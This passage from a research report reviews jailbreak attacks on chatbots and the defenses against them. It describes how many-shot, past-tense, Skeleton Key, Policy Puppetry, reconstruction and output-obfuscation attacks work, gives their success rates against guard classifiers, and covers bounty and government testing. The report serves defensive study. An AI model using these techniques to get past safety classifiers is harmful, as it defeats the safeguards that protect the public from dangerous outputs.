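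Total length had the largest effect on the results, much larger than whether the same space held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The topic of the examples made little difference. Mixing topics also made little difference, which contradicts the earlier finding that variety helps. Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples, taken from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models than the freshly written ones in the original study. Harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they often worked better. Even meaningless filler text could weaken refusals.

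These results may describe a slightly different attack. In most of the tests, the prompt also opened with an instruction that gave the model a secret role, which is a jailbreak technique in itself. With a safe opening instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt came close to the maximum length. With the secret role, the success rate was high in fairly short prompts, fell as they got longer, and rose again near the limit, whereas a power law would suggest a steady climb. Kim and colleagues counted answers instead of measuring loss, so the two sets of curves are hard to compare directly.

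Still, the results suggest that patching a model by training it only on harmful examples leaves a gap. Kim and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B resisted long prompts full of harmful examples better than the base version did, but was more vulnerable to long prompts full of harmless ones. Chat training changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot show which part caused the new weakness.

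### Fixes by other developers and results on newer models

Anthropic briefed other AI developers before it published, and Anil and colleagues mention a disclosure meeting with some of the largest providers, but neither account names the companies. Anthropic's reasons for publishing included that the attack was simple enough for others to discover soon and that it wanted developers to share such exploits openly. It said it had added mitigations to its own systems but didn't specify which.

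Meta gave the most detailed public account of a fix. Its July 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, cites the many-shot study and describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations. Meta reported that this neutralized attacks of up to 256 examples and caused few or no extra refusals of harmless requests. Meta used internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce, and the safety results are mainly for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters.

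Outside tests of the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family were much less favorable. The model gave inappropriate answers to 44–46% of the first question set in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment before they patched it, and to 63.5% of the requests in Chen and colleagues' test. Either Meta's training protected the small model less well, or the protection did not extend to prompts that other people wrote.

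OpenAI and Google do not appear to have described any fixes of their own, but their later models resist the basic attack fairly well. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples, and their rates were still rising as the prompts got longer. It is unclear how many examples were used for some of the study's figures, since it links the 63.5% for Llama to 32 examples in one place and 64 in another. These figures also can't be compared with the 2024 results for GPT-4 to measure the effect of any patch, because the 2024 results came from yes-or-no questions about personality traits.

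These models resisted many-shot prompts but remained vulnerable to other attacks that use the context. Under Crescendo, which leads up to the forbidden request over several turns, GPT-4o answered every request in one test set and 46% of those in the other.

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) found that harmful examples written as plain questions and answers never worked on GPT-5.4, but the same examples presented differently worked in 58% of attempts. Changing the presentation was enough to bring the attack back, whatever had stopped its original form.

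## 2024: Experiments on how far a fix generalizes

Outsiders cannot tell why plain many-shot prompts failed on GPT-5.4, because they do not know which examples, if any, OpenAI trained it on. Researchers who train a model or classifier themselves choose which attacks the fix covers, so they can measure how well it works on those attacks and on others they held back.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

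Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse it when it is reworded as a question about the past. For example, asking how people used to make a weapon calls for much the same information as asking how to make one. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, up to 20 times in this way. They did not add a persona, invented rules or encoding. They counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful.

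They also repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives the ASR for each version.

| Model | Asked directly | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
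| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated tries explain only part of the increase, since a single rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's rate was 65% instead of 88%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 25% instead of 53%.

Changing a request's tense is only a rewording, the second step on the four-step scale of patch generalization, yet refusal training often failed to cover it. Other research has found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, which looks like a bigger change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents a sentence in much the same way whatever its language, but has to represent the past and the present differently. They did not test this. Future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense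 ones, possibly because models treat questions about history as more innocent than hypothetical ones, or because the training data contained more harmful hypothetical requests.

The attack worked almost every time on requests about malware, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contain more words that show they are harmful. Very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, were also harder to get answered than requests for general knowledge.

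R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it to resist machine-generated suffixes, still answered 98% of the past-tense requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o was much less vulnerable to the older suffix attack than its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo, but more vulnerable to the past tense. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, suffixes made on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of those to GPT-4o, while the past tense worked on 47% and 65%, respectively.

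OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering, but they did little better. In summaries of their reasoning, they often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered because it was about history. Their answers tended to be less specific, and some that the judge counted as successful jailbreaks would have been of little use to an attacker. The input filter that OpenAI had put in front of these models had a similar weakness. It blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

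### Adding the missing examples

If refusal training failed because it lacked past-tense examples, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations. They then measured how often it wrongly refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

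| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Past-tense ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The number of refusals stayed at 394, so the number of ordinary conversations can be calculated from the percentages. With 7,500 conversations, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. With 19,300, it refused few of them but still answered about a quarter of the harmful ones. Even this weaker patch compares well with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and answered 27% of the past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The harmless requests are deliberately borderline, so the model would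 refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in everyday use than these figures suggest.

The patch worked on newly written questions whose requests were not in the training data, so it reached the third step, the same technique in new text. However, the test questions probably resembled the training ones closely, since the researchers used one method of rewording throughout the study. They did not report whether the patched model also refused future-tense requests, or whether it became less likely to answer harmless questions about history.

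### One example of each strategy

A company usually learns of a jailbreak from one or a few successful uses. *Rapid Response* simulates this situation. Its researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, protected three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B) with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that screens each prompt. They assumed that the company can recognize a harmful reply after sending it, but cannot check replies while the chatbot is writing them.

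The researchers attacked these systems with six known strategies. They showed the defender a few successful examples of each strategy and held back a variant of each to imitate an attacker who changes the method after a patch.

| Strategy | Form the defender saw | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the prompt until it works | The same, with translated, misspelled or scrambled words |
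| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | It sits inside a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | It also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Invented dialogues | More dialogues |
| Crescendo | Several turns lead up to the request | The same, with encoded messages |
| Cipher | An encoded request | A different code |

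The researchers then used Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, to generate up to 1,000 jailbreaks similar to each example but for other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They updated the defense using the real and generated jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts. Finally, they measured how often the attacks succeeded on harmful requests that appeared in none of the examples.

The researchers compared five ways of using the examples:

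- **Guard fine-tuning** trains the guard classifier further on the new jailbreaks. It gave the best protection on both the seen strategies and the unseen variants.
- **Regex** has a language model write text patterns that match the jailbreaks, a more flexible form of string filter. It did nearly as well on the seen strategies but much worse on the variants.
- **Embedding** trains a simple classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. It also lost much of its effect on the variants.
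- **Guard few-shot** shows the guard the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt. It lost less on the variants than the regex and embedding methods did.
- **Defense prompt** adds a short reminder of the chatbot's principles to the user's message. It sometimes did better on the variants than on the seen strategies.

Given one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the seen strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the chatbots. At those averages, an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its seen form and 3.2% in an altered form, which is about 16 times as often but still far less than before the patch.

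The guard did not achieve this simply by refusing more prompts of every kind. The researchers set its threshold so that it refused harmless training prompts as often as before, and refusals rose only slightly on other prompts from WildChat, the set of real conversations that Piet and colleagues also used. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned what WildChat prompts look like, in which case it could refuse more harmless prompts from other sources.

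The seen strategies fall on different steps of the scale. Skeleton Key reuses much the same text with a new payload, which is the first step, while PAIR writes a new prompt each time, which is the third. Most of the unseen variants also belong to the third step. The encoded version of Crescendo comes closest to a new technique, but the defender already had examples of encoded requests from Cipher. The experiment does not test the fourth step, a technique new to the defender, because it had an example of each of the six strategies.

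### What the generated examples added

To find out how much proliferation contributed, the researchers gave the defender one real example of each strategy and varied the number of generated ones from none to 1,000 per strategy. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) over the seen strategies and unseen variants together. Guard fine-tuning let through 12% of attacks with no generated examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy.

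When they had fewer generated examples, the researchers repeated the data to keep the training set the same size. The guard therefore improved because it saw more varied jailbreaks, not because it trained for longer. This is consistent with how rewording weakened the safeguard in GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot.

Other defenses gained less from generated examples. The attack success rate roughly halved under the regex and embedding methods. With no generated examples, the defense prompt beat both regex and guard fine-tuning, but it barely improved as examples were added. A developer without time to generate examples might therefore do better to add a defense prompt first and fine-tune the guard later.

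Using a more capable generator also improved guard fine-tuning, though less than adding more examples did. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 405-billion-parameter one lowered the ASR by around 40%, though the ASR did not fall steadily across the sizes in between. The generated jailbreaks were often poor. Some strayed from the harmful request, including one that asked for a community warning device instead of a weapon. The method still worked, which suggests that many rough examples of a strategy are more useful for training the guard than a few perfect ones.

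### Whole attack families left out of training

The clearest test of the fourth step leaves every jailbreak out of training. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) took base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no prior refusal training, and trained them on 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 helpful exchanges. They then tested the models on plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak. They compared this ordinary refusal training with a version in which the model learns to reason about a request, and to rate the safety of its own reasoning, before it answers.

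| Attack | Refusal training, 8B | Refusal training, 70B | Reasoning, 8B | Reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play prompts from online communities | 45.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher, which pretends to use a secret code | 58.0% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
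| PAIR | 96.0% | 94.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% |

Ordinary refusal training worked almost perfectly on the kind of request it covered and failed on all five kinds of jailbreak. Adding more examples of the same kind did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests in training from 800 to 5,000, the smaller model's attack success rate fell from 66% to 50% for past-tense requests but rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play prompts. The larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one to role play and Self Cipher, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone does not fix mismatched generalization.

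Refusal training generalized much further when the model was also trained to reason, even though the training included no jailbreaks. Reasoning nearly eliminated two of the five attacks, but persuasion and PAIR still succeeded often. Wang and colleagues found that most successful PAIR attacks invented a role or scenario, so they added an instruction about this to the prompt. The ASR under PAIR fell from 68% to 14% on the smaller reasoning model and from 58% to 4% on the larger one. With ordinary refusal training, the same instruction did not help the smaller model and lowered the larger one's rate only from 94% to 84%. Because the patch was written after seeing the attack, the result doesn't show how well it would work against unseen attack families, but it does suggest that a model trained to reason is easier to patch.

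Wang and colleagues also argue that refusal-trained models already know enough to resist these attacks but fail to use the knowledge. Their evidence is that the ASR fell sharply when they drew many answers to each prompt and kept the best. With 64 answers, it fell from 45.5% to 5.0% for the smaller model on the role-play prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one safe answer is enough, even a model that complied 95% of the time would have an ASR of only about 4% (0.95⁶⁴, the chance that all 64 answers would be harmful).

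Classifiers have the same difficulty. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts, both plain and in three disguises that they considered absent from its training. It blocked 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those in a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in Base64. They then built a much smaller guard that flags unfamiliar prompts and retrains on them. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates, although the slowest case took 38. Llama Guard needed a median of four updates on the same attacks.

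This gap doesn't show in some published detection scores because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless text, and trained simple detectors on a language model's internal activity as it read each prompt. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.996 with ordinary testing, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training. The detectors had partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from, which a separate classifier could do 96.6% of the time.

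Fomin then left whole categories of attack out of the training data. For the two datasets classed as jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% when one was missing to 69.8% when both were. For the two datasets of plain harmful requests, it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because they were so similar that training on one had prepared the detector for the other. The small drop for jailbreaks does not show that the detector worked on a new family of attacks, because two of the mixed datasets, which Fomin did not count in that category, also contain jailbreaks. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

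Some methods depend less on having examples of the attack. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that finds a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and adjusts their strength. Trained only on plain harmful requests, the defense rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. With hand-written jailbreaks and machine-generated suffixes added to the training, it rejected 96.6%. Both versions also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution. One family of attacks could still get through despite the high average, but the result resembles that of the attention-damping fix by Ben-Tov and colleagues, which also worked on suffixes not used to develop it.

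Training a model to refuse some attacks in a family can make others in that family more effective. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that break off partway, which a model tends to continue. After the researchers trained a model to refuse three types of incomplete prompt, most of the other types worked more often. They concluded that the model had learned surface patterns rather than the idea the attacks share. By the definitions used here, this patch failed at the third step.

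### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The researchers chose the test attacks before they knew how the finished defense would respond. An attacker who is refused can try something else, as DAN's users did, and keep whatever works. The unseen variants in *Rapid Response* only partly imitate this, because the researchers did not design them against the updated guards. Fomin likewise warns that testing a detector on datasets left out of its training measures how well it handles unfamiliar prompts, not how well it withstands someone trying to evade it.

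Representation rerouting, a training method that alters how a model processes harmful requests internally, shows how different the two can be. In a separate comparison on Llama-3 8B, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR from 21% to 2% for past-tense requests and from 32% to 4% for persuasive ones. Their own reasoning method lowered it only to 6% and 26%. But *Rapid Response* reports that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting within hours of its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted to them, and none held up, although many had looked strong against fixed attacks.

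A simple adaptation also worked in the *Rapid Response* experiments. Ordinary many-shot prompts never got past Llama Guard 2, so the researchers added text telling the guard how to rate the prompts. Some then got through until the guard had learned from examples.

Developers who rely on rapid response expect attackers to adapt and try to limit what they gain before the next patch. Their success depends on how soon they notice a new jailbreak and how much harm it can do in the meantime. The approach works better against misuse that requires many exchanges with the chatbot than against misuse that needs only one answer. Developers also have to trust the examples used to update the guard, and *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers could corrupt the updated guard by tampering with those examples.

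## 2024 and 2025: Jailbreaks across vendors and separate guard classifiers

The researchers drew up lists of attacks for these experiments, but developers of public chatbots have no such list. Two published prompts worked on several companies' models. Microsoft described Skeleton Key in June 2024, and the security company HiddenLayer described Policy Puppetry in April 2025. Both reworked older ideas, and neither was very long or took a computer search to find.

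### Skeleton Key

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user asks a chatbot to add to its guidelines instead of abandoning them. Under the added rule, the chatbot answers every request and puts a warning before anything offensive, harmful or illegal. In the example in Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, the user also claims to have training in safety and ethics and to need uncensored answers for research. When the attack works, the chatbot confirms the change, and the user can then ask for forbidden material in plain words. In a Crescendo attack, by contrast, the user has to approach each request indirectly.

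The tactic of giving the chatbot replacement rules goes back to DAN and exploits what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. The warning may also help by taking up the first few tokens of the reply, where refusal mostly happens, as Ranti's opening lecture on OpenAI's policies probably did.

Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024 on seven models from six companies: Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. It reported that all seven complied fully with requests on subjects such as explosives, bioweapons, racism and self-harm, but did not say how many requests it made or give a success rate.

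GPT-4 resisted the attack unless the attacker put the new rule in the system message, the part of the input where a developer gives a model its standing instructions. Most chat applications do not let users write this part, but the API does. Microsoft concluded that OpenAI's separation of system messages from user messages made the model harder to override. This protection does not depend on recognizing a particular prompt.

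Microsoft told the other vendors about Skeleton Key before publishing it, but described only its own changes. It set Prompt Shields, a filter for models hosted on its Azure cloud service, to detect and block the attack, and it updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. It did not publish a retest. The closest public evidence on altered versions of the attack is the *Rapid Response* experiment, which included a Skeleton Key variant with an agreeable opening. That experiment tested the researchers' own guards rather than the vendors' fixes.

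### Policy Puppetry

Policy Puppetry presents a request as part of a policy file, written in a format that programs use for settings, such as XML or JSON. A model that mistakes the text for policy may follow it over its training. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) at HiddenLayer combined this format with role play. The role play comes from the DAN family of prompts, and the false authority resembles Skeleton Key's invented rule. ReNeLLM had also hidden requests in structured text, by putting them inside a table or program.

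HiddenLayer used the word "universal" mainly to mean that one prompt could work on every major model, which this report calls attack transfer. According to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to 'Policy Puppetry' Prompt Injection Attack*, the technique worked on models from eight vendors, with minor adjustments for some. A prompt that needs adjusting has not fully transferred, but small adjustments would not delay an attacker for long.

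The SecurityWeek report quotes HiddenLayer but no vendors, so it does not show what, if anything, the vendors changed. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, concluded from its findings that models need additional security tools.

An independent check gave much weaker results, at least on some models. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) ran HiddenLayer's published template on the two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models. It succeeded less than 11% of the time on most of the sets of harmful requests, but about 29% of the time on HarmBench. Without a jailbreak, the models answered almost none of the requests. On three other open models, the template succeeded between 16% and 41% of the time.

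OpenAI released the gpt-oss models four months after HiddenLayer's post, so it had time to train them against the technique. The results do not show that it did, because the models' general training to reason about safety policies could have had the same effect. The researchers also used the published template without adapting it to each model, so their results are a poor guide to how well an altered version would work.

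The HarmBench figure probably overstates the harm because it averages several ways of counting successes, one of which only checks for refusal phrases. A separate score for how specific and harmful the answers were came to about 11 out of 100. The counting method can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks written in less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when measured by keyword search and 2.7% when a language model judged the content.

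### From written rules to a classifier

Microsoft and HiddenLayer both recommended defenses outside the chatbot. Anthropic came to the same view, partly because of early experiments in which it fine-tuned models to refuse red-team attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

Its alternative, published in January 2025, was Constitutional Classifiers, which are guard classifiers trained on text that a language model writes from a list of rules, called a constitution. The rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and name both harmless and harmful subjects. For example, they list explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden.

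Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
3. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including very long ones and ones that take several turns.
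4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless requests and answers, so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary messages.

The constitution makes the system easier to patch because the developer can add a category for a new danger and generate the examples without waiting for attackers to supply them. The second and third steps serve the same purpose as proliferation in *Rapid Response*, but they start from written descriptions of techniques instead of observed attacks.

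One classifier reads the user's prompt, and the other reads only the chatbot's reply. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code for the reply, because a coded reply could get past the output classifier. The output classifier should be less sensitive to the jailbreak method, since a harmful answer is much the same text whether the attacker used a persona, a suffix or 256 invented dialogues.

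Users see a chatbot's reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability *p* that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the classifier's score after token *t* is

score = (1 − ω) × *pₜ* + ω × max(*p₁*, …, *pₜ*)

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The maximum reflects how the system works in use, since one high estimate ends the reply for good. But a classifier trained on the maximum alone learns from only one token in each example, which can make training unstable, so Anthropic begins with the separate estimates and phases the maximum in.

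### The bounty program

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part. Over two months, they tried to find a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent 4,720 hours on this by Anthropic's best estimate, which relies partly on self-reported time. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

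A language model graded each answer by comparing it with one written by a version of Claude without safety training, using a list of key facts for each question. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's. None of the 113 reports submitted met this standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. When Anthropic required the full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports combined.

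Even these partial successes may overstate what the attackers achieved. In many of the best reports, attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out an answer so long that it happened to include many of the listed facts. One report appeared to contain answers to every question, but Anthropic traced this to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

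Programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question in a long process. In its simplified model, an attacker as good as the best participant gets a detailed answer to each step 60% of the time, so the chance of getting one for all of ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But real steps are not independent, and a person with some training may need help with only a few, so Willison's objection still applies to more skilled attackers.

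The prototype's larger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The bounty therefore showed only that a classifier too strict for practical use could withstand thousands of hours of attack.

### Success rates and costs

Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a longer list of harmless subjects, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against the prototype on a sample of prompts from the bounty, and against the practical version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks.

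| Test | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty prompts, prototype | 14% | 0.5% |
| Machine-written jailbreaks, practical version | 86% | 4.4% |

The bounty prompts had an attack success rate of just 14% even without classifiers, because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the guards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts. The prompt classifier alone reduced the attack success rate to 2%, and the output classifier brought it down to 0.5%.

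The machine-written jailbreaks are a better test of whether a patch generalizes. Anthropic built them by combining known attacks, new attacks of its own and transformations such as ciphers, and kept only those that worked on a model without safety training. Of these, 5,681 used techniques that Anthropic had left out of the data augmentation, so at least some belong on the fourth step, a technique the classifiers had not seen. But Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset, which probably makes the 4.4% somewhat too low. None of these prompts came from someone reacting to the finished classifiers.

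The practical version needed 23.7% more computing than Claude alone. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as expected, since the rules covered chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same method to the broader rules used in the bounty, the system wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic.

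The protection covers only the subjects in the constitution. Claude's response to a persona prompt asking how to pick a lock would still depend on its refusal training.

### The public challenge

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them when they had passed each level. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

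No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer for the last one. The other two got all the answers, but neither relied on one method that met Anthropic's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

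The most successful strategies included ciphers, role play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. All were known before the classifiers existed. Some ciphers worked even though Anthropic had trained the prompt classifier specifically to block attempts to set up a code.

Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants had a grader to confirm that an answer was correct, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them when it noticed a weakness.

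### Testing by government institutes

Government testers have had much more information about the systems they test than volunteers in public contests, who have to guess how a system works. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the companies' voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic began with consultations and later gave both institutes access to its systems at several stages of development.

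That access included unreleased configurations, internal security information, early safeguards and data about the classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers used it to look for ways around the protections, and Anthropic changed its defenses based on what they found. The US center's parent agency, NIST (2025), credited the center's tests with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. UK AISI described its role as finding weaknesses in the companies' systems and helping to fix them.

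These accounts come from the participants, all of whom wanted to promote the partnership. They are good evidence that testers found flaws and that the companies responded, but not of how well the fixes withstood altered attacks. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute said his team had still jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He said models had become more resistant mainly because companies had put effort and money into safeguards, not because smarter models had learned to recognize harmful requests on their own.

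The arrangement also depends on the companies' cooperation. In 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. eWeek noted that a review after release can still find problems, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch.

### Arguing from the speed of repair

If testers can eventually break every system, a developer cannot justify releasing a dangerous model by claiming that its safeguards are unbreakable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, from researchers at Redwood Research, the UK institute and elsewhere, lays out a different argument. Its hypothetical developer claims only that the model, with its safeguards, keeps the expected harm below a set limit. The argument measures safeguards by the time they cost an attacker:

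1. Red-teamers try to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer records how many each one has answered after a given number of hours, and adds time for the accounts that a real attacker would lose to bans.
2. The developer estimates how long a novice, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, would take to cause harm using an unprotected model. It then adds the time needed to get around the safeguards.
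3. Experts estimate how many novices would be willing to spend that long. The result is compared with the risk if the model did not exist.

As one of its safeguards, the developer patches jailbreaks. It collects them from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty program, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. It adds them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. The safety case defines a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work, so a jailbreak that lasts one day would cover only a small part of an attempt.

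How much the daily updates add depends on how well each patch generalizes. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs answers to 50 questions that arise during a project, asks ten a day, and takes 40 hours to find a jailbreak. If the jailbreak keeps working, the safeguards add 40 hours of work. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after a day and each replacement takes another 40 hours, the novice needs five jailbreaks, which take 200 hours to find. But if each patch blocks only the original wording and rewording takes an hour, the total is 40 + 4 × 1 = 44 hours, so the daily patches add four hours.

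The developer also has to find the jailbreak before the 24 hours can begin. A small group that keeps its method private, as some Discord users tried to do, could use it for a long time before then unless the output classifiers catch it. An attacker who knows all the questions in advance could ask them within the first day.

The 24-hour interval is an assumption about a hypothetical company. It is plausible for a classifier but ambitious for a large chatbot, which takes far longer to retrain. As a slower fallback, the safety case has the developer keep red-teaming after release and forecast the risk a month ahead. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model. This requires good estimates of how much work a jailbreak takes, which the UK institute measured in 2025 and 2026 by timing its own testers.

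### The 2026 redesign

Further testing of the 2025 classifiers revealed two weaknesses, which Anthropic described in a January 2026 paper. Anthropic thanked both government institutes and FAR.AI in the paper for testing versions of the system. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the chatbot put them together. In output obfuscation, the chatbot disguises its answer, for instance by using harmless-sounding names for chemicals. Both attacks exploit the fact that one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so neither could interpret the two together.

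Such disguises make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined them and to 49% under another. Anthropic was not reassured, because the difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability even less.

Anthropic replaced the old classifiers instead of training them on the new attacks. The new exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing, so Anthropic reduced the amount in two steps. First, a small classifier checked every conversation and sent about a tenth of them to a larger one. Then, in the final system, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity. It adds almost no computing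 because the chatbot has to compute that activity anyway.

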